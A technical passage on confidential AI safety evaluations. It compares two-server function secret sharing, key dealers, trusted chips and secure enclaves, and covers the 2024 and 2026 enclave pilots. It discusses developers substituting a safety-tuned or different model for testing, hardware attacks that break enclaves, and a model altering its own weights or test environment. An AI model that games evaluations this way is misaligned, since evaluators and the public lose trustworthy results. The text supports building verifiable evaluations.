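These checks require the servers to evaluate every position in the list. That would be impossible for a 64-bit number, so Mosformer breaks each comparison into many small ones, with lists of at most a few dozen entries.

*Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two servers make the keys together and then check them. A key for a 16-bit input takes 5.7 milliseconds to make and 3.3 to check. In 1,400 trials, the team introduced seven kinds of error while the servers were making the keys. The system rejected every error of six kinds, but only 105 of 200 of the seventh. It rejected the seventh kind only when one binary digit of the secret position was 1, so a server that cheats this way learns that digit from whether the keys are rejected.

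If the company and the institute use an outside dealer, they could test its keys with rehearsals. The dealer would deliver ten complete sets of keys, and the servers would then pick one at random for the real test. They would use the other nine to run made-up weights on made-up questions, for which both sides can compute the right score themselves. A dealer that falsified one set would have a one in ten chance of corrupting the real test, and would otherwise be caught. The drawback is that ten sets for the multiple-choice test would take up about 2.5 petabytes on each server.

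### Entering a different model

Even with all these protections, the company can enter any weights it likes. A secure protocol only has to match what a perfectly honest intermediary would do, and the company could give that intermediary the wrong file. Xue and colleagues therefore classify "input substitution" as permitted behaviour. Dong, Weng and colleagues (2023) worry in *Fusion* that a provider might use a low-quality model without telling its customers. In a safety test, the company would be more likely to substitute a model it had trained to refuse questions about weapons, or one with the relevant knowledge removed.

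Developers choose which version of a model to submit for testing. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), traced the 27 private versions mentioned earlier to Meta, which tested them before releasing Llama 4. Meta then publicised the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the model it released. That test rewarded pleasing answers, but a developer could use the same method on a weapons test by submitting a version tuned to give harmless ones. Two-server computation would make the substitution harder to detect, because one set of masked weights looks like any other.

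If the company has to publish a commitment before every run, anyone can count how many times it has entered weights. It is harder to prove that the weights it enters are the ones it committed to.

The servers could compute the hash of the shared weights themselves, but this would be very slow. SHA-256, a common hash function, takes more than 20,000 logical operations for every 64 bytes. Hashing the 42 GB of weights that Sigma uses for Llama2-7B would therefore take over 13 trillion operations, each on secret data.

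Chen and colleagues avoid hashing by making the tags themselves the commitment. For each weight $x$, the company holds $x$ and a number $M$, and the institute holds $\Delta$ and a random number $K$, such that

$$M = K + \Delta x.$$

The company cannot switch to another weight without guessing $\Delta$, and the institute learns nothing about $x$ because it never sees $M$. The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Conan, the company proves that the committed model reaches a certain accuracy on a set of questions the customer chose. After that, the two sides run the same committed weights on the customer's private questions.

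With small image models of two and seven layers, the commitment and proof took less than 75 seconds. Classifying one private image over a slow connection took 11 seconds with the two-layer model and 76 seconds with the seven-layer model. Language models would be much harder. Chen and colleagues note that exponentials, divisions and square roots each take 3,000 to 11,000 multiplications in the form their system uses, and a language model needs millions of these operations for one prompt.

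The method has other limits in a safety test. It assumes that the customer, here the institute, follows the protocol. The company also has to see the questions used in the accuracy proof, so the institute could use only harmless questions in that proof. The commitment is proof only to the institute, because anyone who knows $\Delta$ and $K$ can compute a valid $M$ for any weight. The public would have to trust the institute.

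### Linking the tested model to the product

A proof that the company tested the committed model does not show that its customers get the same model. In principle, the company could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer it sells. It already sees its customers' prompts, so secrecy would not prevent this. To save computation, it could prove only a random sample of answers, as long as it did not know in advance which ones. As in the audit of the test, 100 random checks would almost certainly reveal a substitution that affected 5% of answers.

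Spot checks without proofs take less computation. The institute could include 200 harmless questions in the secure test and have the servers reveal the model's answers to them. After the release, it would ask the product the same questions and compare the answers. In the BERT experiment described earlier, at least 3% of answers differed between Sigma and ordinary software, so about six differences in 200 would not be suspicious. If 40 answers differed, the institute would have good reason to suspect that the released model was not the one it tested.

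The company could recognise these questions and send them to the tested model. The institute should therefore ask them from ordinary accounts, at different times and among other questions. A more serious problem is that a model trained only to refuse questions about weapons might answer all the harmless ones just as the product does. To detect that, the institute would have to send some of its real questions to the product, which would use them up because the company can read them there.

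Even then, the comparison fails if the company entered a version without safety training, which evaluators often want to test. The product would refuse questions that the tested model answered, so the institute could not tell whether the two shared an underlying model. A check made in January is also weak evidence about a product that the company updates in March.

A team working inside the company, like METR's at Anthropic, could check more directly. If it had access to the production system, it could hash the weights in use and compare the result with the commitment in minutes. The company may store its product's weights in a different number format from the one the servers use, so the commitment should cover the original file and an exact rule for converting it. The team would also have to confirm that the company was using the hashed file to serve customers.

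### Swapping the test

The institute can substitute its input too. It could use easier questions for one company than for another, or replace the weapons questions with prompts designed to make the model reveal its training data. The company would see only masked numbers in either case.

The remedy, which Rajore and colleagues proposed for audits, is for the institute to prove that it is using the questions it committed to. This proof requires far less computation than the one for the weights. At four bytes per token, 1,000 questions of 128 tokens take up about half a megabyte, so the servers would have roughly 80,000 times less data to hash than for Llama2-7B. If the institute uses the same commitments for every company, each company can also confirm that its competitors took the same test.

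The commitments also protect an honest institute. If a company failed the evaluation and claimed that the institute had swapped the questions, the institute could show the proof and open the committed questions to an auditor both sides accept.

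## Can the dealer be removed or replaced?

Every candidate for dealer has either some tie to one of the two sides or too little to lose from cheating, and thieves can steal from even an honest dealer. *Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for two military organisations that want to check whether their satellites will collide without revealing the satellites' paths, and that would struggle to find a dealer they both trust. The company and the institute could do without a dealer, but they would then need another way to produce the masks, Beaver triples and FSS keys.

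### Making the keys between the two servers

At each level of an FSS key's tree, the dealer computes a correction word from the two servers' seeds on the side leading away from the hidden number $\alpha$. Without a dealer, each server can pick its own starting seed, and they can hold shares of $\alpha$, but neither can tell which nodes are on the path to $\alpha$.

Doerner and shelat solved this in 2017 with their Floram system. Each server expands every node on a level, then uses $\oplus$ to combine all the left-hand seeds into one string and all the right-hand seeds into another. Nodes off the path have identical labels on both servers, so the seeds expanded from them cancel when the servers' strings are combined, leaving only the seeds directly below the path.

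Suppose a level has two nodes and only the second is on the path. The left-hand seed below the first node is 5 on both servers. Below the second node, it is 9 on server 0 and 3 on server 1. Server 0 computes $5 \oplus 9 = 12$ and server 1 computes $5 \oplus 3 = 6$. XORing the two results gives $12 \oplus 6 = 10$. A dealer would have computed the same value from the second node alone, as $9 \oplus 3$.

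The servers now have shares of two candidates for the correction word, one for each side. The next binary digit of $\alpha$ determines which one they need, so they select it with a small two-party protocol that hides the digit. They need the result before going down a level, so the method takes at least one exchange of messages per level. Floram's keys worked only with binary shares, but Xing and colleagues extended the method to shares that add up as ordinary numbers, which language models need.

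Removing the dealer eliminates the non-collusion assumption in the direct arrangement, because the company and the institute are the only parties left. In the outsourced arrangement, the assumption is still needed because the two operators could collude.

Making keys without a dealer requires far more communication. In *KORD*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran Xing's software and found that each server sent 277 kilobytes to make one key for a 16-bit comparison. A dealer would send each server about 300 bytes. They then estimated the time needed to supply all the comparison keys for one run of ResNet-18, a small image model, over a 1-gigabit link. A dealer took 54 seconds to make and send its keys. Without one, the traffic alone would take at least 6 minutes according to Xing's formula, or 6 hours if the measured traffic is extrapolated to 32-bit numbers.

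If each of Llama2-7B's 45 million activations per question needed one such key, the traffic for each question would take between 6 minutes and 6 hours, even at 9.4 gigabits per second. The institute's 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take between four days and eight months.

These figures don't include computation, which is a bigger problem. Because neither server knows the path, each has to expand the whole tree. A tree for 16-bit numbers has 65,536 leaves, but one for 32-bit numbers has 4.3 billion, and the servers would need millions of them. So they would have to break each comparison into smaller ones, as Mosformer does with its three servers. The number of rounds is less of a problem, because the servers can make many keys at the same time. By Peng's count, a 32-bit comparison key takes 519 rounds, which means waiting 52 seconds on a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip.

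VeriFSS, the dealer-free system that Xue and colleagues tested with deliberate errors, also protects against a cheating server. It needs two rounds per level. With a 50-millisecond round trip, a session took 1.15 seconds whether the servers certified one key or 64. Making and checking each 16-bit key takes 9 milliseconds, so producing the 45 million keys for a single question one after another would take almost five days. Many processors in parallel could shorten this, but the servers would also need Beaver triples, which this method does not produce.

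### Two-party protocols without FSS

Without a dealer, FSS loses much of its advantage. Peng and colleagues measured 7.4 kilobytes of preprocessing traffic for a 64-bit comparison in MP-SPDZ, a general library for secure computation that can compare numbers without FSS keys. The figure fell to 1.5 kilobytes in large batches. Xing's software needed 545 kilobytes for a comparison of only 16-bit numbers. Giving up FSS reduces preprocessing traffic, but the servers then exchange more messages during the test.

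Such protocols often use oblivious transfer. One server offers two messages and the other receives one of them. The sender does not learn which message the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message. This is enough to multiply numbers held on different servers. Suppose server 0 has 3, server 1 has 2, and they work modulo 64. Server 1's number is 10 in binary, so they need two transfers:

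- For the last digit, server 0 picks the random number 20 and offers 20 or $20 + 3 = 23$. Server 1's digit is 0, so it takes 20.
- For the next digit, server 0 picks 40 and offers 40 or $40 + 2 \cdot 3 = 46$. Server 1's digit is 1, so it takes 46.

Server 1 adds its two numbers to get 66, which is 2 modulo 64. Server 0 adds its random numbers and negates the total to get $-60$, which is 4 modulo 64. The shares 2 and 4 add up to 6, the correct product.

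A 64-bit multiplication takes 64 such transfers, so homomorphic encryption suits large matrix products better. Suppose the company holds the weights $W$ and a share $X_0$ of the model's current values, and the institute holds the other share, $X_1$. The institute encrypts $X_1$ and sends it to the company. The company multiplies the encrypted share by $W$, subtracts a random matrix $R$ and returns the result. The institute decrypts this to get $WX_1 - R$, and the company computes $WX_0 + R$. These are shares of $WX$.

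With this method, the weights never leave the company's server, even in masked form. An advantage over Sigma is that the institute has no encrypted copy that someone could unlock years later. Both sides need to trust only the mathematics of the encryption and their own computers. They still need protection against altered shares, because the attack in *Muse* worked on protocols of this general type.

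BOLT and BumbleBee, two recent systems for language models, use homomorphic encryption for matrix products and oblivious transfer for the other functions. According to Ma and colleagues, both need less communication than IRON, the first such system. But they are still slow. At BumbleBee's speed in the *SecMoE* experiments, 1,000 questions of only eight tokens each would take more than three weeks, or over 30 minutes per question. Sigma would need about four minutes to make, send and use the keys for one 128-token question on Llama2-7B, though the models and machines differ too much for an exact comparison.

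Special hardware can speed up oblivious transfer. *Silentflow* (2025) describes a small chip that produces the random material for it. With it, image models ran 4.6 times as fast as with CrypTFlow2 and 4 times as fast as with Cheetah, two earlier dealer-free systems. But the design relies on trusted hardware, so both sides would again have to trust something besides the cryptography.

### Several dealers or a third server

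The company and the institute might accept a group of dealers more readily than a single one. A group can easily produce masks. Each dealer supplies a random number, the servers add the numbers together, and the total is a safe mask as long as at least one dealer keeps its number secret.

Beaver triples are harder, because the servers also need the product of two masks, and no dealer knows either mask in full. Three dealers can get round this if at most one of them is dishonest and the servers work modulo a large prime. Each dealer supplies an ordinary triple. Suppose the first supplies shares of $3 \times 4 = 12$ and the second shares of $5 \times 7 = 35$. The servers treat each pair of factors as the start of a straight line:

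| Position | First factor | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from the first dealer | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2, from the second dealer | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 3, multiplied with the third dealer's triple | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| 4, the new triple | 9 | 13 | 117 |

Extending a line takes only additions, so the servers can do it on shares. They use the third dealer's triple to multiply 7 by 10. The products of two straight lines lie on a quadratic curve, so the first three determine the fourth:

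$$12 - 3 \cdot 35 + 3 \cdot 70 = 117 = 9 \times 13.$$

A dishonest dealer that colludes with one server can learn one point on each line. Determining a line takes two points, so the new factors remain secret. Two colluding dealers would have two points on each line and could work out everything.

FSS keys cannot be combined this way, because each key hides its number inside a tree of seeds. The dealers would have to make the keys jointly with a protocol like Floram. If two dealers did so, one honest dealer would be enough, but the company and the institute could run the same protocol themselves without having to trust a dealer.

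Adding a third computing server, as in Mosformer, is a more practical alternative. If the company and the institute each run one server and an outsider runs the third, the outsider could collude with either of them to read the other's secret, just as a dealer could. Unlike a dealer, the outsider would also have to stay online throughout the test.

*Cavern* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar system for two parties and a helper, which may be a "possibly untrusted" dealer. The system protects against cheating only if a majority of the three parties is honest. This reduces the threat from a dealer that sends false keys, but not from one that secretly gives its masks to the institute.

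If the functions were split among more servers, more of them would have to collude to break the scheme's privacy. But the keys would also be much larger, and Sigma's two-server keys are already so large that there is little room for growth. *DDH-based schemes for multi-party function secret sharing* (2026) reports keys up to ten times smaller than those of earlier multi-party schemes, but its scheme also needs an honest majority.

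### Putting the dealer on a chip

The two sides could each install a small chip that does the dealer's work, instead of trusting an organisation to do it. In August 2026, Huang, Maeng and Suh proposed the distributed function accelerator (DFA), a protected module next to the cache inside each server's graphics processor. According to Xue and colleagues, who build on the design, the two modules first check each other's identity and agree on a secret key that neither server's owner can read. Both modules then use this key and a counter to generate the same masks and seeds.

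Because both modules start from the same random numbers, they compute identical correction words without exchanging messages. Each then evaluates only its own server's half of the function, using each correction word as soon as it is ready. The servers no longer receive, store or copy FSS keys. The modules expand 50% more seeds in total than a dealer and two servers would, but this is much quicker than moving the keys.

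VIGOR-DFA, which Xue and colleagues published in October 2026, extends the module so that it also checks the graphics processor's work. These are the reported times for 128 tokens on a network that carries one gigabyte per second:

| System | BERT-Base, time | BERT-Base, data sent beforehand | Llama2-7B, time | Llama2-7B, data sent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside dealer, semi-honest servers | 18.8 s | 17.1 GB | 279 s | 256 GB |
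| DFA, semi-honest servers | 1.42 s | 0.1 GB | 18.0 s | 0.81 GB |
| VIGOR-DFA, one server may cheat | 3.83 s | Under 0.001 GB | 63.1 s | Under 0.001 GB |

The DFA figures combine measurements on real graphics processors with a simulation of the module. Most of the gain comes from not sending keys. At one gigabyte per second, key delivery takes 17.1 of the 18.8 seconds for BERT-Base and 256 of the 279 seconds for Llama2-7B. If a dealer delivered its keys in advance, Llama2-7B would take about 23 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for DFA. The modules would therefore do little to speed up the test itself, but the institute and the company would each avoid storing 255 terabytes.

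In VIGOR-DFA, the module makes a fixed copy of the graphics processor's results before choosing the random numbers for the tag check, so the server's owner cannot swap in different results afterwards. The module also records which masks it has used and releases no result until the check passes. Most of the extra time is spent on matrix products, because the graphics processor computes them once for the values and once for each of three authentication tags. At the reported speed, the institute's 1,000 questions would take about 18 hours.

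Those times come from a performance model that Xue and colleagues fitted to DFA's published results. They acknowledge that two times per language model are too few to determine the five quantities they fitted. They also say that tests of the hardware and of a deployment are complete, but their comparisons between whole systems still depend on the performance model. In that model, VIGOR-DFA is about ten times faster than a Shark-type system with an outside dealer.

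KORD, which Peng and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each server a separate chip and leaves the rest of the FSS system unchanged. Each server starts with a share of the number that a key must hide. Its chip encrypts the share, and the two servers exchange the encrypted shares. Each chip then decrypts both shares, adds them and builds the key from seeds that the two chips derive from a common secret. It returns only its own server's half of the key and erases the hidden number. This takes one round regardless of the tree's depth, and each server sends 8 bytes for a 32-bit key.

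Peng and colleagues estimate that KORD would cut the time to make and send the ResNet-18 keys from 54.3 seconds with a dealer to 1.54 seconds. The estimate leaves out the triples for matrix products and the transfer of finished keys into the server. The team has built a prototype on a programmable circuit board, where 60 test keys were correct, but has not manufactured a chip. A fast connection for delivering the keys does not exist yet. KORD also assumes that both servers follow the protocol.

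### Has trust in a dealer become trust in a chip maker?

An outside dealer holds the masks but never receives the masked values. A VIGOR-DFA module has both, so it can recover every hidden value, as DFA's modules can. Xue and colleagues therefore concede that FSS "adds no formal confidentiality" over letting the module remove the mask and calculate the function directly. FSS does not make their system faster either. In their model, BERT-Base takes 3.82 seconds with direct calculation and 3.83 seconds with the default mixture of methods. They keep FSS partly so that the same programs can run on systems where the module is not trusted.

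They also accept that a single server with one protected module would require the same trust in hardware. The second server helps check the graphics processor, because splitting each tag between two owners prevents either from forging it. But the second server adds no protection if someone extracts a module's secrets.

KORD keeps more of the original separation, because its chips make keys and do not handle the masked values. But those values are on the server next to the chip, and opening either chip exposes both sides' masks. The institute could therefore unmask the company's weights without anyone's help by opening its own chip. With an outside dealer, it would have to bribe or steal from another organisation.

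The security proofs for KORD and VIGOR-DFA do not cover physical attacks of this kind. Xue and colleagues point out that small security chips have been sold with exploitable flaws. The company could ask a third organisation to keep the institute's chip in a sealed room, but it would then have to trust that organisation almost as much as it would have to trust a dealer.

Old chips are also a risk, because the institute could record the encrypted messages that pass through its server and open the chip years later to decrypt them. The two sides should therefore pair the chips again for each evaluation and destroy the shared secrets afterwards. As with a dealer, an outsider could not easily confirm the deletion.

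The manufacturer must also be honest and careful. Each chip checks the other's identity before accepting it, but KORD's design does not provide the certificates needed for this check, so they must come from elsewhere. If the manufacturer kept copies of the identity keys, or a thief stole them, someone could build a false chip that passed the check and received the shared secret. A flaw in a widely used chip could expose every test that relied on it, whereas a dishonest dealer can betray only the tests it serves.

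A manufacturer would still need access to one of the servers to steal anything. KORD's chips have no network connection of their own and do not run software that someone could replace, so an inspector has less to examine than in a dealer's whole computer system. A large manufacturer also has more to lose than a small specialist dealer. But it may not be neutral. DFA and VIGOR-DFA, both based on Nvidia's A100, would be part of the graphics processor. Nvidia has invested in leading AI developers, so it has the same kind of financial tie to them as the cloud companies do.

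Xue and colleagues offer a second mode for users who distrust the hardware. In this mode, the module receives no shared secrets and only speeds up calculations on its own server's data. The keys must instead come from an outside dealer or from a slow protocol between the two servers.

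## Would a secure enclave do the same job for less?

If the company and the institute are willing to trust a chip to make the masks, they could instead trust one to run the whole test. Inside a secure enclave, the processor decrypts the weights and prompts and runs the model on ordinary numbers, so nobody needs masks, Beaver triples or FSS keys. At the speed Rajore and colleagues measured for TRUCE, Llama2-7B would answer the institute's 1,000 multiple-choice questions in about a minute. Two servers would need hours, plus days to receive their keys. In an enclave, the model could also write out answers and reason at length almost as fast as on an unprotected machine.

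The drawback is that one machine holds both secrets in readable form, so their safety depends on the hardware and on the software that both sides allow to run there.

### How an enclave evaluation works

A chip that supports enclaves leaves the factory with secret numbers burned into it. It derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation that would run as follows:

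1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a temporary key, encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops.
2. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will run the model. The chip signs a report of these hashes, which is the attestation.
3. The company and the institute each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Each sends a fresh random number that the report must include, so that nobody can reply with an old report.
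4. Each side uploads its code and its secret over an encrypted connection. The enclave made the key for this connection when it started and put the public half in the signed report, so only the software in the report should be able to read the data.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

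The side that starts the enclave can switch it off at any time but gets no other privileges.

A matching hash proves that the software is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. If the software allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and alter the software. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer to come from public source code that anyone can rebuild to get the same hash. One honest person can then expose a substituted program by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch. But the chip's own firmware is secret, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

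Reviewing code is harder when the code is a trade secret. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Since a language model consists mostly of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch, a company could in principle hide its architecture this way. The list prevents leaks but does not show that the hidden code treats the model fairly or matches what customers use.

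An enclave also makes it much easier to check which weights the company has entered. It can hash the readable file in the ordinary way, which takes a minute or so for Llama2-7B, and publish the hash with the score. Checking that the company's product uses those same weights is just as hard as before.

### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first attempt at an enclave evaluation, made in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The researcher who proposed the test could see the model's whole architecture.

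Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. The test was too small to show much about speed at scale. Nothing in it was confidential, so neither organisation had to decide whether it trusted the enclave with a real secret.

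Google DeepMind took that step in 2026. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. The evaluation institute AVERI used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unpublished prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

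The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100. Google loaded the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind did not see either evaluator's prompts or the replies, and neither evaluator saw the weights. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores or prompt counts, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety.

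The pilot also fell short of the procedure. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in place. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect this code nor confirm that it used only approved functions. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but private signing keys go into each build, so a rebuilt copy would not match. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI's assurance that Google could not read the prompts therefore depended partly on Google.

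### The non-collusion assumption behind enclaves

Enclaves also rely on a non-collusion assumption, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The cloud company controls the machine and the chip maker controls the secrets that make the chip trustworthy, so users have to trust that the two will not work together.

The two pilots divided these roles differently:

| Role | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
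| Developer | Anthropic (represented by GPT-2) | Google |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Chip makers | AMD and Nvidia | Intel and Nvidia |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

In 2026, Google owned the machine that processed AVERI's prompts, which Google was not supposed to see. The weights never had to leave Google's infrastructure, so Google took much less risk than AVERI did. AVERI had to trust Intel and Nvidia not to help Google see the prompts, even though Google buys their chips. The same kind of commercial tie would count against using a cloud company as the dealer.

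None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and the pilot was still a clear improvement on sending them through the ordinary interface. But a sceptical evaluator would want a different company to run the cloud, or at least to verify the attestation, and the software allows both. Trask and colleagues plan to address the attestation problem in later work.

### Attacks on enclave hardware

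A cloud operator that can break the chip's protection alone doesn't need the chip maker's help. Since autumn 2025, researchers have shown several times that someone with physical access to a server can do this with cheap equipment.

The attacks exploit tradeoffs in how server chips protect memory. An enclave for a large AI model has to encrypt hundreds of gigabytes without slowing the machine, so chip makers left out some protections that would be practical for smaller amounts. An attacker can exploit their absence by placing a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

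Battering RAM, one of the first such attacks, worked only on an older type of memory. KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind it, warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the necessary access and leave no trace. In October 2025, another team published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. SecurityWeek reported that it can extract the keys that processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors and run an AI model unprotected while the attestation appears valid. In a safety test, the institute could check the attestation, find nothing wrong and upload its prompts to a machine where the operator can read them.

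TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and its equipment slowed the machine down. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more powerful attack that interferes with the memory while it runs at full speed. The parts cost $159, and the attacker needs only one short visit to the machine and control of its software. The attack, which Google researchers helped discover, affects enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's TDX, which the 2026 pilot used, an attacker can forge an attestation. In TDX's default mode, the attacker can also expose the memory of someone else's enclave without leaving any sign of tampering.

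AMD and Intel regard such attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to fix TEE.fail. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research did not change its earlier position. In a longer statement on the previous attacks, Intel (2025) pointed to an optional mode in newer processors that adds some protection, and said customers should understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. The optional mode only partly protects against DDRop, since De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge an attestation.

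Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design distrusts whoever operates the cloud software but trusts whoever keeps the hardware, although these are usually the same company. This distinction makes the makers' position reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers or a careless administrator, but it offers little to an evaluator who worries about the cloud company itself, as AVERI would have if it distrusted Google.

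Other attacks need no device in the machine. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that researchers disclosed in November. Both target AMD's enclaves and require control of the hypervisor, the software that runs a cloud server's virtual machines. Mior, which also requires control of the server's start-up software, can fake an attestation. In laboratory tests, it gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

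AMD treats these flaws as its responsibility. It has issued firmware for Mior and a processor update for Skyfall, and it planned to give server makers the remaining updates in November and December 2026. Trask and colleagues explain that a machine cannot misreport the version of its chip firmware, so the institute could insist on these updates before uploading anything, but no such update is coming for TEE.fail.

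The connection to the enclave is another weak point. A standard attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine or its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a user verify a genuine enclave and then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The 2026 pilot also tied its connection to the attestation, though SC Media does not list it among the affected systems.

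### Who should house the machine?

Because physical access can defeat an enclave, the choice of host determines whose secret is most at risk. If the company houses the machine, it could tamper with it to read the prompts, and the institute could do the same to copy the weights if it were the host. An outside host could take both, as could the neutral intermediary that enclaves were meant to replace.

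An outside host with an enclave is still safer than an intermediary that can open the files. The host would have to tamper with the hardware, which an ordinary hacker could not do over the internet. Because the running time is short, the two sides could also inspect a machine in a locked room, watch it during the test and take it out of use afterwards. That would be much harder with two servers and a dealer. Intel says that owners can identify their machines during attestation, which could confirm that the prompts are going to the machine in the locked room. But inspection might miss a chip or memory module altered before delivery, and few cloud companies would let customers guard their servers.

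An enclave avoids one risk of the direct arrangement, which leaves the institute with a masked copy of the weights that someone could unlock years later. The enclave's temporary keys exist only while it runs. If nobody broke into it during the test and it destroyed those keys properly, a later leak of the chip's signing key would let someone forge new attestations but not decrypt the old memory.

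However, a successful attack on the enclave during the test exposes both secrets, whereas a break-in at either server in the direct arrangement exposes only the secret of that server's owner.

### Larger models and agents

Enclaves can already run models of roughly the size that leading developers use. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, run in an enclave covering eight graphics processors. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion weights, 57 times as many as Llama2-13B, the largest model that Sigma has run. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, so they have an interest in good results.

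The enclave slowed ordinary use of GLM-5.1 by 6.7%. When Pour Demain added a tool that records the model's internal activity, the enclave's overhead rose to 33%. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting messages between the main processor and the graphics processors, and the tool requires many more of these messages. Even so, the result matters for evaluators who want more than a score, because they could study what happens inside a hidden model and take away only the findings that the developer has agreed to release.

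The largest models need a cluster of machines, and nobody has yet published a confidential evaluation run on one. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between graphics processors might reveal proprietary information about a model. Encrypting the messages would not hide their timing.

Agents are easier to evaluate in an enclave than with two-server computation, because an enclave runs ordinary software. The institute could put a command line, a set of files and a simulated company network inside it, and the agent could take hundreds of steps at nearly normal speed. Tasks that need the live internet are a problem, since the enclave is supposed to prevent data from leaving. Neither pilot tested an agent.

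Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help contain advanced models in cybersecurity tests. They write that if a model altered its own weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. That would require continuous checks, because the measurements in their procedure cover software as it loads and would not by themselves reveal a later change in memory.

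The table compares an enclave with two-server FSS in the direct arrangement.

| | Secure enclave | Two servers with FSS |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted parties | Chip makers, the machine's host and whoever verifies the attestation | A dealer that colludes with neither side |
| Effect of a breach | One machine exposes the weights and the test | One server exposes its owner's secret and a masked copy of the other side's |
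| Hidden architecture | Possible, but the evaluator then cannot inspect all the code | No; both sides and the dealer must know it |
| Largest model in published tests | About 744 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
| Agent tasks | Practical if the tools run inside the enclave | Impractical; every step needs more keys and a long wait |
| Real use | A proprietary model on unpublished prompts in 2026 | Experiments with public models and datasets |
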